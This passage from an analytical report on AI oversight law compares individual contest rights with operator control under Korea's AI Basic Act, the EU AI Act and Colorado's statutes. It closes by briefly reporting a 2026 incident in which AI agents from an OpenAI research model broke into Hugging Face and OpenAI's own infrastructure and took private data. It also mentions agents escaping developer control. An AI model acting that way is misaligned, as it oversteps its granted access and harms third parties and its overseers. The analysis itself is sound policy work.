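### How much each conception depends on vigilance

Operator control depends more on the checker's vigilance than contest review does, at least where a company relies on someone watching individual results. The overseer gets no signal that a particular rejection is wrong, and the coding experiment suggests that people miss many unflagged errors while feeling confident. In a contest, the applicant has complained and may have told the reviewer what the tool got wrong. But this requires vigilance from the applicant, who must first suspect an error in a system she can't see, whereas the company has all 900 results.

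A company can rely less on the overseer's alertness by tracking how often the overseer rejects the AI's decisions, planting errors to see if the overseer catches them, and having a second person check a sample. But a right to contest decisions can't work unless the applicant is alert to possible mistakes.

Human reviewers and overseers catch different mistakes. A reviewer can learn from an applicant who contests a rejection that she spent her two-year career gap caring for a parent, which wouldn't appear in the system's logs. An overseer can notice that the hiring tool has started to reject twice as many people with career gaps, a pattern no single applicant could see. The overseer may also catch errors in an applicant's favour, which nobody complains about.

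Human reviewers and human overseers could both miss a hiring tool that had marked down applicants for career gaps since its first day. The monthly figures would not change, and the rejected applicants might never learn the reason. To find the fault, someone would have to test the tool with pairs of CVs identical except for the gap.

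## South Korea: explanation rights and operator duties in one legal order

South Korea has legislated for both kinds of oversight. Its data protection law lets people object to a fully automated decision and have it explained, and its AI Basic Act requires companies to manage and supervise certain AI systems. The two laws overlap because the AI Basic Act also includes a general principle that people affected by AI should receive an explanation.

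The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, calls it the world's first AI law to apply in full across industries. The drafters modeled it on the EU's AI Act but banned no uses of AI and set much lower fines. They also left much of it unfinished, and the chairman of the legislature's judiciary committee urged members to pass the bill first and repair it later.

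Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, has both studied this dispute and taken part in it. In 2021 he advised the government against the EU's approach, and a subcommittee he chaired drafted the prototype for the official reform plan.

### The principle in Article 3

Under Article 3 of the Act, affected persons should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI system's final result, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. The Act defines a person as affected if an AI product or service significantly affects their life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The applicant with the two-year gap would probably qualify, and Article 3 does not require her rejection to have been fully automated.

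However, Article 3 doesn't specify who must give the explanation or by when, and it gives the applicant no right to a new decision. It also seems to lack an enforcement mechanism. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, the Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, may investigate suspected breaches of the rules on labelling, high-impact AI and the safety of very large systems. That list doesn't include Article 3. The principle therefore has little practical effect unless a more specific duty implements it, although a court could use it to interpret such duties.

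### The right in the data protection law

The applicant has a firmer right under Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), in effect since March 2024. If a fully automated decision significantly affects her rights or duties, she may refuse it. The company must then disregard the decision or decide again with a person involved, unless it has a good reason not to. She may also ask for an explanation, and companies must publish the criteria and procedures they use for automated decisions.

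The applicant has no right to refuse if she consented, if a statute authorised the decision, or if the decision was necessary for a contract. Article 22 of the GDPR has similar exceptions, but a company that relies on consent or a contract must still offer human intervention. In Korea, such a company owes only an explanation and, under PIPA's implementing decree, a limited review, in which the applicant may submit further information and ask the company to consider whether to take it into account. She could explain her two-year gap even if she had agreed to automated screening, but she could not insist that a person decide her application again.

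Like Article 22, Article 37-2 covers only fully automated decisions, so the right disappears if a recruiter takes a real part in the rejection.

### Article 34's duties for high-impact AI

To count as high-impact, Korea's equivalent of high-risk, a system must be likely to significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and it must be used in an area the Act lists. These areas include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, public services, schools, and decisions such as hiring and lending.

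A company that provides such a system must:

- make and run a risk management plan;
- make and carry out a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data, as far as this is technically feasible;
- make and run a user protection plan;
- arrange for people to manage and oversee the system;
- keep documents that show what it has done.

South Korea's law sets out the duty of human oversight in a single line, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lists five abilities that an overseer must have. The Korean legislature left the detail to the ministry's decree and guidelines.

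Each company must first assess for itself whether its system is high-impact, and may ask the ministry to confirm the answer. Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026) reports that only around ten had asked by mid-September. The complaints about unclear criteria suggest that companies do not find the question easy, even though so few have asked for confirmation.

### Developer, reseller, employer, applicant

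In Park's example of a hiring tool, A develops the tool, B resells it unchanged, C uses it to recruit, and D applies to C for a job. In the warehouse case, the software firm is A, the logistics company is C, and the rejected applicant is D.

The Act places its duties on two groups of "AI business operators": those that develop and provide AI, and those that use AI supplied by a developer to provide AI products or services. Employer C might seem to belong in the second group. Before the ministry issued its guidelines, Future of Privacy Forum thought the two groups effectively separated developers from deployers.

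The ministry disagrees. Under its guideline on high-impact AI, a company's status depends on whether it provides an AI product or service to somebody else. Reseller B does, but Employer C only uses the tool in its own work. That makes Employer C a "user", which the Act defines as someone who receives an AI product or service.

| Party | EU AI Act | Korean Act, as the ministry reads it |
|---|---|---|
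| A, developer | Provider, with full duties | Business operator of both kinds, with full duties |
| B, reseller | Distributor, with light duties | Business operator of the second kind, with many of the same duties as A |
| C, employer | Deployer, with duties towards D | User, whom A and B must protect |
| D, applicant | Affected person, whom the duties protect | Affected person, outside most of the duties |

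The results are odd. A and B must tell C that the tool runs on AI, which C presumably knew when it bought the tool, but nobody has to tell D. The user protection plan also protects C. The ministry expects efforts to compensate users after an incident, which Park considers excessive because C can rely on its contract.

D does benefit from Article 35, under which companies should assess a high-impact system's effect on people's fundamental rights. But they need only "endeavor" to do so, in Park's translation, and face no order or fine if they don't.

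According to Park, the ministry wanted to spare the many ordinary businesses that use AI, and it reinterpreted the Act to avoid amending it. He also points out that AI policy went to the part of the ministry that grew out of the telecommunications regulator. Telephone customers need protection from a powerful network company, but a large employer buying software from a start-up is usually the stronger party. The ministry's history may well have shaped its approach, though this is hard to prove.

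The problem gets worse if C builds its own tool, because A and B are then no longer involved. At a Seoul seminar reported in Kim Dong-won's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026), the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a lender that assesses applications with AI it developed itself. The lender could argue that it provides loans, not AI, so it is neither kind of business operator and need not tell applicants about the AI. Kang wanted the law to rule this argument out, since people who don't know that AI assessed them can hardly challenge the result.

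### Whether the ministry's reading fits the text

The Act defines users and affected persons separately, and Article 3 entitles affected persons to an explanation. In language similar to Article 3, the explanation plan in Article 34 covers the final result and the main criteria behind it, within technical limits. It does not name a recipient, whereas the next item in the list requires "user" protection plans. The legislature could have used the same word in both items if it had wanted only users to receive explanations. The natural reading is that the explanation plan puts Article 3 into practice and should reach applicant D.

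As the ministry reads the Act, the duty to explain falls on A and B, who have probably never dealt with D. A and B could give C an explanation for D, but Article 34 would not oblige C to pass it on. Article 3 would work far better if C, the employer, were a business operator.

Park thinks a court could reach that result. In his view, a company that provides AI products "by use of" a developer's AI is more naturally a deployer than a developer or reseller, and the legislature was copying an EU law that imposes duties on deployers. The ministry's guidelines do not bind the courts.

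The Act's text supports the ministry in other respects. An employer that rejects an applicant has not provided her with an AI product in any ordinary sense. The Act also expressly directs both the notice about AI and the protection plan to users. The legislature is therefore partly responsible for D's exclusion from these two duties, and Park accepts that the Act needs amending. On explanation, however, the ministry's reading leaves Article 3 with almost no practical effect.

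The guidelines do not follow the ministry's reading consistently either. When users are not the people affected, the guideline on business operators' duties recommends designing the protection plan with affected persons in mind and considering their opinions every three or six months. Park sees no basis for this in the statute, but a developer who followed the advice would at least hear from people like D.

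### Oversight as a list of tasks

The same guideline turns Article 34's five duties into 23 items, which the table below condenses. Developer A counts as both kinds of business operator, so it has to do everything in the table.

| Duty | Main tasks in the guideline | Who carries them out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify, analyse and deal with risks; set up a responsible team; share information | Both kinds of business operator |
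| Explanation | Prepare the grounds for results and an overview of the training data | Those that develop AI |
| | Write the explanation policy and carry it out | Those that provide products or services using AI |
| User protection | Manage data, test the system, monitor it in use and act on feedback | Both |
| Human oversight | Set standards and methods for human involvement, inspect regularly and train people | Both |
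| Records | Document the measures and keep the documents | Both |

The tasks for human control include providing a way to detect errors and a kill switch. In the warehouse case, the software firm might add an alert for a sudden rise in rejections of people with career gaps, and a control that stops the tool from sending more emails. These are forms of operator control, although the logistics company, which runs the tool, has no duty to watch for the alert.

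Park argues that developers cannot perform some of these tasks, namely live monitoring, collecting feedback, regular inspections and training. Unless they also run the system, they usually have no direct contact with the people it affects and no practical way to intervene in a customer's use of it. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may not know who its users are. The EU avoids this difficulty by requiring providers to design systems that people can oversee and deployers to carry out the oversight.

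His argument is strongest for software that customers install on their own computers. Many hiring tools run on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor scores across all its customers and could stop the tool for everyone at once. But the developer could not judge whether a particular applicant would make a good warehouse supervisor, or put her back on the shortlist. The developer can build a kill switch in either case, but someone at the logistics company is more likely to notice when the tool should be switched off.

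Park proposes matching the form of human oversight to the type of risk. For systems that affect people's rights, such as hiring tools, he wants a human in the loop, provided by the deployer who makes the final decision. For systems that affect safety, such as those in power plants, he prefers a human on the loop, and thinks developers should provide it so that they can act in an emergency.

### What happens when the employer adds a recruiter

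The ministry's guideline on identifying high-impact AI largely excludes uses in which a person takes part in the decision. It covers hiring only if the process is fully automated, but it also covers some loan assessments that AI significantly influences. In January 2026, SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고* reported the ministry's explanation that a system could be high-impact only if no human intervened, and that little more than cars at Level 4 automation and above currently met the test. Level 4 cars can drive themselves within set conditions without a human ready to take over. Yet the decree exempts self-driving cars from some or all of the Article 34 duties if they meet the laws for their sector, so much of the regime may not apply to the ministry's main example.

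The warehouse tool rejects people without anyone reading their applications, so it could still be high-impact. The logistics company could change that by having a recruiter make the decisions. In the EU, the recruiter's involvement would take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR but would not by itself take the tool outside the AI Act. In Korea, the same change could end both the right to refuse under PIPA and the duties under Article 34. The applicant would then have only the principle in Article 3, which no one is clearly required to carry out.

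Lee Geun-woo (2026), in *‘고영향 AI’라는 낯선 이름*, explains that under the guideline, high-impact status depends first on the area of use and then on the severity of the impact, including how far people really intervene. The impact of a tool that corrects spelling in CVs would not be severe enough to qualify, while a tool that ranks applicants in effect chooses who is rejected. Lee, a lawyer, doubts that an employer could avoid high-impact status by adding a recruiter who simply copies the ranking. He adds that a screen with only an approve button creates evidence that the human role was a formality.

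This fits the guideline's wording better than the ministry's simpler statement in January, but companies still can't tell how much human involvement is enough. In November, Kang was still asking for clearer criteria for cases where staff consult an AI score before deciding. The experiments on automation bias are a reason to set a high standard.

### Article 32 and frontier systems

Article 32 applies to AI systems of exceptional size, whatever people use them for. Under the decree, a system must meet three conditions:

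- its training took at least 10^26 computing operations in total;
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- its risks could have a broad and significant impact on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The company must then identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's life, and set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety accidents. It must submit the results to the ministry. The article does not mention loss of control, though an AI agent that escaped its developer's control and damaged other companies' computers would presumably count as a safety accident.

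Park found that no Korean model had reached 10^26 operations. According to ZDNet Korea's *시행 두 달만 재정비 나선 AI기본법* (2026), the ministry explained that a company would need to run tens of thousands of graphics processors for months to reach that level, and it thought no Korean company was covered in practice.

It is less certain whether foreign models meet the standard. Park cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that put xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 operations and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26, but cautions that such figures are speculative. SBS reported in January that virtually no model anywhere yet met the standard. Both accounts can be right, because a model may pass the computing test and fail one of the others. The Act applies to companies abroad whose activities affect Korean users or the Korean market, so Article 32 for now mainly affects American developers.

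Park also doubts that training is the right thing to measure, since a model's abilities increasingly depend on how much computing power it uses while answering.

Article 32 requires a company to reduce risks and respond to accidents, but its text does not require anyone to halt a model or to keep the ability to halt one. The company decides whether to respond by shutting the model down, and the article sets no level of danger at which the model must stop running. Park traces part of the article to California's SB 1047, a vetoed bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but the Korean statute omits that requirement.

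The ministry's safety guideline adds detailed requirements, which Park describes as rigorous but broad and ambiguous. A court could not treat the guideline as part of the Act, whatever it recommends about stopping a model. Korean oversight policy is therefore oddly uneven, because the ministry's guidelines call for a kill switch in a high-impact hiring tool, while the Act does not expressly require one in a frontier model.

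### Orders, fines and the grace period

If the ministry finds a violation, it can itself order the company to correct or suspend the practice. Such an order could in effect halt a frontier model, but only if the company had broken the law. If the company had assessed its risks, set up its monitoring and reported to the ministry, and the model then behaved dangerously, the ministry would have to argue that the precautions were too weak to satisfy Article 32.

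The maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$20,000. The Future of Privacy Forum lists three grounds for it: disobeying an order, failing to give the required notices about high-impact or generative AI, and, for certain foreign companies, failing to appoint a representative in Korea. A software firm that arranged no human oversight for its hiring tool would breach Article 34, but by this list it would risk a fine only if it also disobeyed an order to correct the breach. The fine would be negligible for a frontier developer that spent billions on its model, though a suspension order could cost it far more.

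The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines, during which it will investigate only serious matters, such as deaths or human rights abuses. Lee Geun-woo points out that the grace period suspends the penalties but not the duties. Korea's first year can't show whether the duties work, because companies had little reason to fear breaking them.

### The unfinished reform

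The amendments that took effect during 2026 did not solve these problems. *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the first, which parliament approved in December 2025, reorganised the presidential AI committee and increased support for the industry but left the disputed duties and penalties unchanged. Further changes took effect on 21 July 2026 and, according to *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (Lee Kwang-wook, 2026), strengthened measures such as those promoting AI in the public sector.

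A larger revision is in preparation. The presidential committee has instructed the ministry to make the Act protect affected persons instead of users, and to divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. This would bring applicant D back under the Act's protection. In March the ministry gave its own examples of possible amendments, including a definition of "deployer" and a test for frontier systems based on actual risk instead of computing power. ZDNet Korea noted a concern that a European-style definition of deployer would extend the law to a great many businesses that only use AI.

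In September, officials and experts began drafting legal text from these ideas and considered writing alternative versions of the most disputed articles, according to Lee Na-yeon's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026). The ministry planned to carry out the reform in the last quarter of 2026. In mid-November, Kang was still calling for the basic definitions to be settled.

Business groups, by contrast, want lighter rules. Park Dong-hae (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*, reports that the Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 changes in October and objected that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as AI sold to customers. Less than three weeks later, Kang warned that companies might claim the rules did not cover their internal AI. If both concerns are genuine, employers still do not know, ten months after the Act took effect, whether they have duties under it.

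Some members of parliament want stronger operator control. Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, counted nine amendment bills from late June to early August. One would make companies set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance. Another would let the state designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety, which comes closer to regulating dangerous models than Article 32 does. A third would extend high-impact status to AI that allocates work or manages staff.

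The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told Seoul Shinmun that Korea was in no position to slow AI development, and he presented clearer safety rules as a way to speed it up. The ministry aims to publish revised guidelines on high-impact AI in January 2027, or by the middle of that year at the latest. The grace period could also end in January, so companies may become liable to fines just as the ministry revises its guidance on which systems the duties cover.

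## Where the two conceptions conflict and where they support each other

Strengthening contest rights does not have to weaken operator control, or vice versa. The logistics company can reread one application and also monitor its tool, and South Korea has legislated for both. Conflicts between the two come from limited money, limited political attention and disagreement about who should make the final decision.

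### The case for calling them rivals

The two conceptions give power to different people. A right to contest decisions lets a rejected applicant make the company reopen her case, even against its wishes. Operator control leaves the company to judge which errors matter. It may decide that 30 doubtful rejections out of 900 are tolerable, and none of those 30 people can challenge that judgment.

The two conceptions also depend on different officials. In the EU, data protection authorities enforce Article 22 of the GDPR, while market surveillance authorities enforce Article 14 of the AI Act. Hiring more staff for one kind of authority does not strengthen the other.

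Within a company, contesting decisions and controlling the system compete for the same staff time. Suppose 40 applicants challenge rejections made with a CV-screening tool, and each review takes half an hour. The recruiter could have spent those 20 hours testing the tool with pairs of CVs that differ only in a career gap. The reviews might reinstate three or four people, while the tests might uncover a fault that affects hundreds or find nothing.

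The two conceptions probably conflict more in politics than over working hours. A legislature that passes either kind of law can claim to have dealt with human oversight, and few voters will ask whether the human reviews a single decision or monitors a whole system. Businesses that want lighter rules can then accept one kind of oversight and campaign against the other.

### The case for calling them complements

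Programmers in the coding experiment caught flagged errors far more reliably than unflagged ones, and a complaint flags a possible error. An overseer with only 900 scores would not know where to look, but she would if she heard that 20 rejected applicants all had career gaps.

Reviewers, in turn, need the operator's help. A recruiter can't reassess a rejection properly if the company kept no records, if nobody can explain the score, or if the software won't let her reinstate anyone. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a 2026 law on automated decisions, a review is meaningful only if the reviewer can find out the main factors behind the tool's output and its material limitations. The law also requires the software's developer to give the employer instructions for conducting such reviews.

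Complaints help the overseer find faults in the system only if someone sorts them by cause and passes on the totals. If 20 complaints go to 20 recruiters, and each reinstates one applicant and closes the file, nobody sees the pattern. Quick reversals could even hide a fault by satisfying the people most likely to go to a regulator. Article 22 of the GDPR does not require anyone to sort complaints or report the totals. Article 26 of the AI Act requires monitoring but does not mention complaints from affected people.

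### Three hard cases

Suppose the hiring tool is right about 95% of the 900 applicants but wrongly rejects the woman with the two-year gap. Monitoring would show that the tool works well, and lowering the cut-off far enough to admit her might also admit a dozen weaker candidates. Operator control therefore gives the company no reason to act, but a right to contest the decision does. That right also creates some inconsistency, since another applicant with the same history who never complains stays rejected.

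It is hard to check whether such reviews are honest. At an October 2026 hearing on Colorado's rules, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026), participants asked whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether the reviewer changes the outcome. Counting changed outcomes would be misleading, because if the tool is right 95% of the time, careful and careless reviewers will both often confirm its rejections.

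Now suppose the tool rejects 60% of applicants with career gaps but only 50% of equally qualified applicants without them. Over a year, 10,000 people with gaps apply to the software firm's customers. The tool rejects 6,000 of them, about 5,000 of whom it would have rejected even without the gap. So each rejected person has roughly a one in six chance of having been rejected because of the gap, and none of them can tell whether they were. A reviewer who reopens one file may find a respectable reason for the rejection and uphold it.

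The software firm could find the difference by comparing the two groups. Correcting the tool would protect next year's applicants but do nothing for the 1,000 or so it had already wronged. A right to contest could help them if employers had to tell all 6,000 about the fault and offer each a review, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to offer one. In this case, the individual right is useful only after the operator has found the error.

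The conflict is sharper in a benefits system. An agency might use one to pay housing support to 50,000 households and wrongly cut off 1,000 of them. If the agency relies on appeals, those 1,000 must cover their rent without support while they wait. If the operator uses its strongest power, the stop button, the other 49,000 may go unpaid too, which would harm the people oversight should protect.

The agency needs an orderly shutdown, so the chemical plant is a better model here than the escalator. The agency could keep paying everyone and suspend only new cut-offs until staff had checked them. Some households would receive money they were not entitled to, and the agency would have to decide how much of that to accept to prevent evictions. Colorado's October 2026 draft rules applied a similar idea to individual cases. They would have required companies to pause an adverse outcome, where possible,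 while correcting a person's data, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026).

The draft also presumed that a company could reasonably afford a human review if a decision caused a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need. But Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law does not think the Act applies to state and local governments, although the statute lists public benefits among the areas it covers. The department only encouraged them to comply voluntarily. Families who depend on a government agency could therefore lack a right that a rejected loan applicant has.

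### Lobel's right to a machine's decision

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) reverses the usual argument for human involvement. She argues that where a machine outperforms people, the law should sometimes give people a right to demand its use, require organisations to use it, and even prohibit human intervention.

She thinks lawmakers apply a double standard, because they examine a machine's failures without asking how often people fail at the same task. She would compare people and machines on six points: performance, access at scale, how well anyone can explain their decisions, how easily anyone can trace their failures, how much they can improve, and who is liable. She attributes the double standard partly to people's tendency to favour existing arrangements, feel losses more keenly than gains, distrust what seems artificial and overestimate their own performance.

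Aviation is her strongest example. International rules let aircraft fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. She also supports Governor Gavin Newsom's 2023 and 2024 vetoes of California bills that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks, since a driver who overrides the system could make the truck less safe. Her example from government is a proposal to clear eligible people's criminal records automatically so that they don't have to apply.

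Lobel anticipates objections about job losses and privacy. She replies to the first that whether a machine is safe is a separate question from how society should support the workers it replaces. On privacy, she argues that preventing arbitrary treatment usually requires more complete data. A firm that has no record of which applicants are disabled, for example, will struggle to find out whether its hiring tool rejects them more often.

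Ben Green finds that people often override algorithms at the wrong times. He takes this as a reason to be stricter about adopting algorithms, but it also helps Lobel's argument, since she could conclude from it that judges should lose the power to override. She claims that risk scores reduce overall racial bias in criminal justice. If judges keep their discretion, however, a score's accuracy on paper is not enough to show how well judges and scores perform together.

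Her comparison requires an outcome that people can agree on and measure. They can count crashes or check whether a criminal record met the legal conditions for clearance, but an employer has no such measure for the applicants it rejects. Even for crashes, her evidence is incomplete. She cites a federal figure that human error accounts for 94% of serious crashes, but this does not show how many crashes a machine would cause in the same conditions.

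She also treats two kinds of human intervention alike, criticising Article 22 of the GDPR and a New York bill that would have required a human to make the final hiring decision alongside the limits on self-driving vehicles. But taking the wheel from a self-driving truck can cause a crash within seconds, while reviewing a rejected application a week later endangers nobody. A legislature could accept her argument about overriding a system while it runs and still let people appeal afterwards. The logistics company could forbid recruiters to adjust scores while the tool runs but let a recruiter reinstate an applicant who shows that the tool misread her history.

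A duty to automate would also require much of what operator control involves. Requiring a machine is justified only while it outperforms people, so someone has to keep measuring its performance and be able to withdraw it if that performance falls. In aviation, trained pilots still stay on board and can take over if the autopilot fails.

### Explanation and complaint under the AI Act

Articles 85 and 86 add individual rights to the EU's AI Act, which otherwise mostly regulates operators. Neither article was in the Commission's 2021 proposal.

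Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most systems that are high-risk because of their use, including hiring tools, but not those in critical infrastructure. It does not apply where EU law already provides the same right.

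Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act does not require a solely automated decision, so the logistics company could not avoid it just by having a recruiter approve the tool's rejections. But the applicant would be entitled only to an explanation, not to a new decision. She probably can't use Article 86 against the company before December 2027, when the Act's duties for hiring tools start.

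Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has breached the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant need not be affected, so a trade union could complain about the hiring tool on behalf of applicants who never learned about it. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article does not give the complainant a right to a ruling on her own case. The GDPR gives complainants stronger rights, because a data protection authority must tell them the outcome and they can go to court if it fails to deal with their complaints.

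If the two articles are used together, one person's rejection could lead to an investigation of the tool. Suppose the company explains that the two-year gap lowered the applicant's score by 30 points. She could send that explanation to the authority, which could examine the tool and make the software firm correct it. Her own rejection would still stand unless she could also rely on another law, such as one against discrimination.

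### What remains of Colorado's law

Colorado originally joined the two conceptions more closely. Its 2024 AI Act required organisations that used high-risk systems to protect people from discrimination by those systems and to let them appeal. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act as the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. The Act never took effect. The legislature postponed the organisations' duties from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

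| | 2024 Act, never in force | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Deployers had to take reasonable care | No separate duty; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Managing the system | Risk management programme, impact assessment and annual review | No equivalent duty on deployers |
| Explanation | Statement of reasons after an adverse decision | Description of the decision and the tool's role within 30 days |
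| Correction | Chance to correct wrong personal data | Kept |
| Human review | On appeal, "if technically feasible" | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general |

According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the 2024 Act, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, the state would have presumed that a deployer took reasonable care if the deployer met several conditions, including running a risk programme and offering an appeal. The presumption would therefore have depended on both controlling the system and letting individuals contest its decisions. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes the new bill as moving away from broad governance and towards disclosure, correction and human review.

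This supports the view that the conceptions compete, at least for political support, because the legislature kept the contest right and dropped most of the operator's duties, but it does not show that the right led legislators to drop the duties. Legislators had spent two years trying to amend the Act. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, notes that the Act had also become a prime target of the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws. EPIC also objects that many of the organisations most likely to use these tools are exempt.

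The surviving right is in some ways stronger than Europe's. It applies if a tool's output materially influences a decision, even one made by a person. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of a manager who looks at an AI ranking of several hundred applicants and mainly interviews those at the top. The ranking may count as a material influence, so the employer can't rely on the manager's involvement to escape the Act. The reviewer must have training, access to the relevant evidence and authority to override the decision. The reviewer also must not "default to the system output", a requirement that addresses automation bias more directly than most laws do.

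A request for human review can still fail because of cost. The October draft listed the employer's size, the cost of the review and the availability of reviewers among the factors that decide whether a review is commercially reasonable. It also gave employers 45 days to complete a review. With up to 30 days for the original notice, the warehouse applicant could wait two and a half months for an answer, by which time someone else might have the job. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says that no official estimate of the overall cost exists. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months to prepare or, failing that, staged deadlines starting with human review.

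The operator control that remains in the Act consists mainly of disclosure and record-keeping. The software firm must tell employers about known risks and explain how to monitor the tool, and employers must keep records for three years. The Act does not require employers to carry out the monitoring, assess the tool or stop using it. Discrimination law still gives employers and developers some reason to test their tools, because courts can hold both liable and the Act voids contract terms that would pass one company's liability to the other. But an applicant would first have to discover the discrimination, and no applicant could do so in the example of the 6,000 rejections.

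Enforcement may be weak. Individuals cannot sue under the Act, and the legislature set aside $46,190 for the attorney general's department, assuming it would need two-fifths of one full-time employee. Until 2030, companies will generally have 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, but he can sue without waiting if the violation was knowing or repeated.

The department adopted its final rules in late November 2026. xAI, an AI developer, has challenged the Act in federal court and has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the Act. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that the attorney general may not enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. The 1 January start date may therefore pass without enforcement.

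## Why a right against decisions does not reach general-purpose models

Colorado's right to human review, like Article 22 of the GDPR, applies to decisions about a person. The developer that supplies the language model inside a hiring tool makes no such decision, and thousands of other businesses use the same model for other purposes. A right to contest decisions therefore gives nobody a claim about the model itself, however dangerous it may be.

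### The argument in six premises

The argument rests on what a contest right needs in order to work. Most of the premises come from the wording of Article 22.

1. There must be a decision.
2. The decision must concern an identifiable person.
3. It must have legal effects for that person or affect them in a similarly significant way.
4. A machine must make it without meaningful human involvement.
5. Someone must be able to reconsider it.
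6. The review comes after the decision and deals with one case at a time.

The right applies only if all of the first five conditions are met, and a general-purpose model that nobody has yet put to a particular use meets none of them. The sixth premise describes a remedy that would do little about the worst harms such a model could cause.

A model turns an input into an output, such as a paragraph or a number. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates a prediction from a recommendation, a recommendation from a decision, and a decision from its execution. Suppose the language model gives the warehouse applicant a score of 41. Before anyone decides how the score will be used, the model can do no more than produce it. The score leads to a rejection only because the tool has a cut-off of, say, 50 and the logistics company lets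 it email everyone below that.

There is also no identifiable person to hold the right. The training data probably included information about millions of people, but the developer did not build the model to assess any of them, and a job applicant whom the model might later be used to assess has not yet sent in her CV. Nobody can name in advance the people a dangerous model might harm, so a right that protected them would have to cover everyone at risk, and would in practice be a safety rule.

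A model's abilities also have no legal effect on anyone. If a developer releases a model that has a small chance of causing a disaster, the release may make everyone slightly less safe, but it changes nobody's legal position. Rights to contest decisions apply to a refusal or loss that has already happened, so they do not cover this risk.

Whether a human is meaningfully involved in a decision depends on how a deployer uses the model. One employer might use it to suggest interview questions, while another lets it send rejections that no one has read. Both use the same model, so the test for human involvement cannot be applied until the model is in use.

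The logistics company can reread the CV and put the applicant back on the shortlist, but the AI developer can't. The developer could retrain the model, but that would change its output for every customer and would still not reopen her application.

Reviewing individual cases afterwards makes sense for a wrong rejection because the company can usually undo it. It makes much less sense when a model helps someone break into a hospital's computers or escapes its developer's control, because the harm may fall on many people at once and a later review would not reverse it.

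Some of these conditions are drafting choices, and legislatures have relaxed several. Colorado's law covers decisions that a tool merely influences, Quebec's has no threshold of significance, and South Africa's protects companies as well as people. But a statute that combined all three features would still not apply to an unused model, because it would need a decision about someone and a person who could change it. Legislatures could not drop those two requirements without creating a different kind of right.

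### A language model that ranks applicants

The missing conditions are met once a company uses the model to rank people. Punzi and colleagues divide AI-assisted recruitment into five stages. Software extracts information from CVs, converts it into numerical form, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision. A rented language model can carry out the first three stages. In the warehouse case, it might have misread a date during extraction and recorded a two-year gap that did not exist, or it might have correctly identified a real gap and given it too much weight in the score.

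The applicant does not need to know which of these happened. The logistics company rejected her without anyone reading her application, she has lost a chance of a job, and a recruiter could reverse the rejection. Article 22 therefore applies, either as a prohibition or, if an exception allows the automation, as a right to review. Her claim is against the logistics company, which can ask the software firm what went wrong or read the CV itself.

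Article 22 might still cover the recruiting tool in Punzi and colleagues' example, even though recruiters make the final decision. If they look only at the shortlist, they have not considered anyone left off it, and those applicants could argue that the ranking alone rejected them.

In either case the right applies to one use of the model and does not change the model itself. If the recruiter finds that the tool misread a date and reinstates the applicant, the model may go on misreading dates for the software firm's other customers. The AI Act likewise separates the software firm's duties for the hiring tool from the AI developer's duties for its model. As Punzi and colleagues explain, the developer would have both sets of duties only if it also sold a hiring tool.

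### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability. The incident has prompted bills in the United States, and it is a much harder case for a right to contest decisions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model the company did not intend to release. Copies of it ran as agents with weaker safeguards than OpenAI applies to its public products. The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and they obtained a limited amount of private data.

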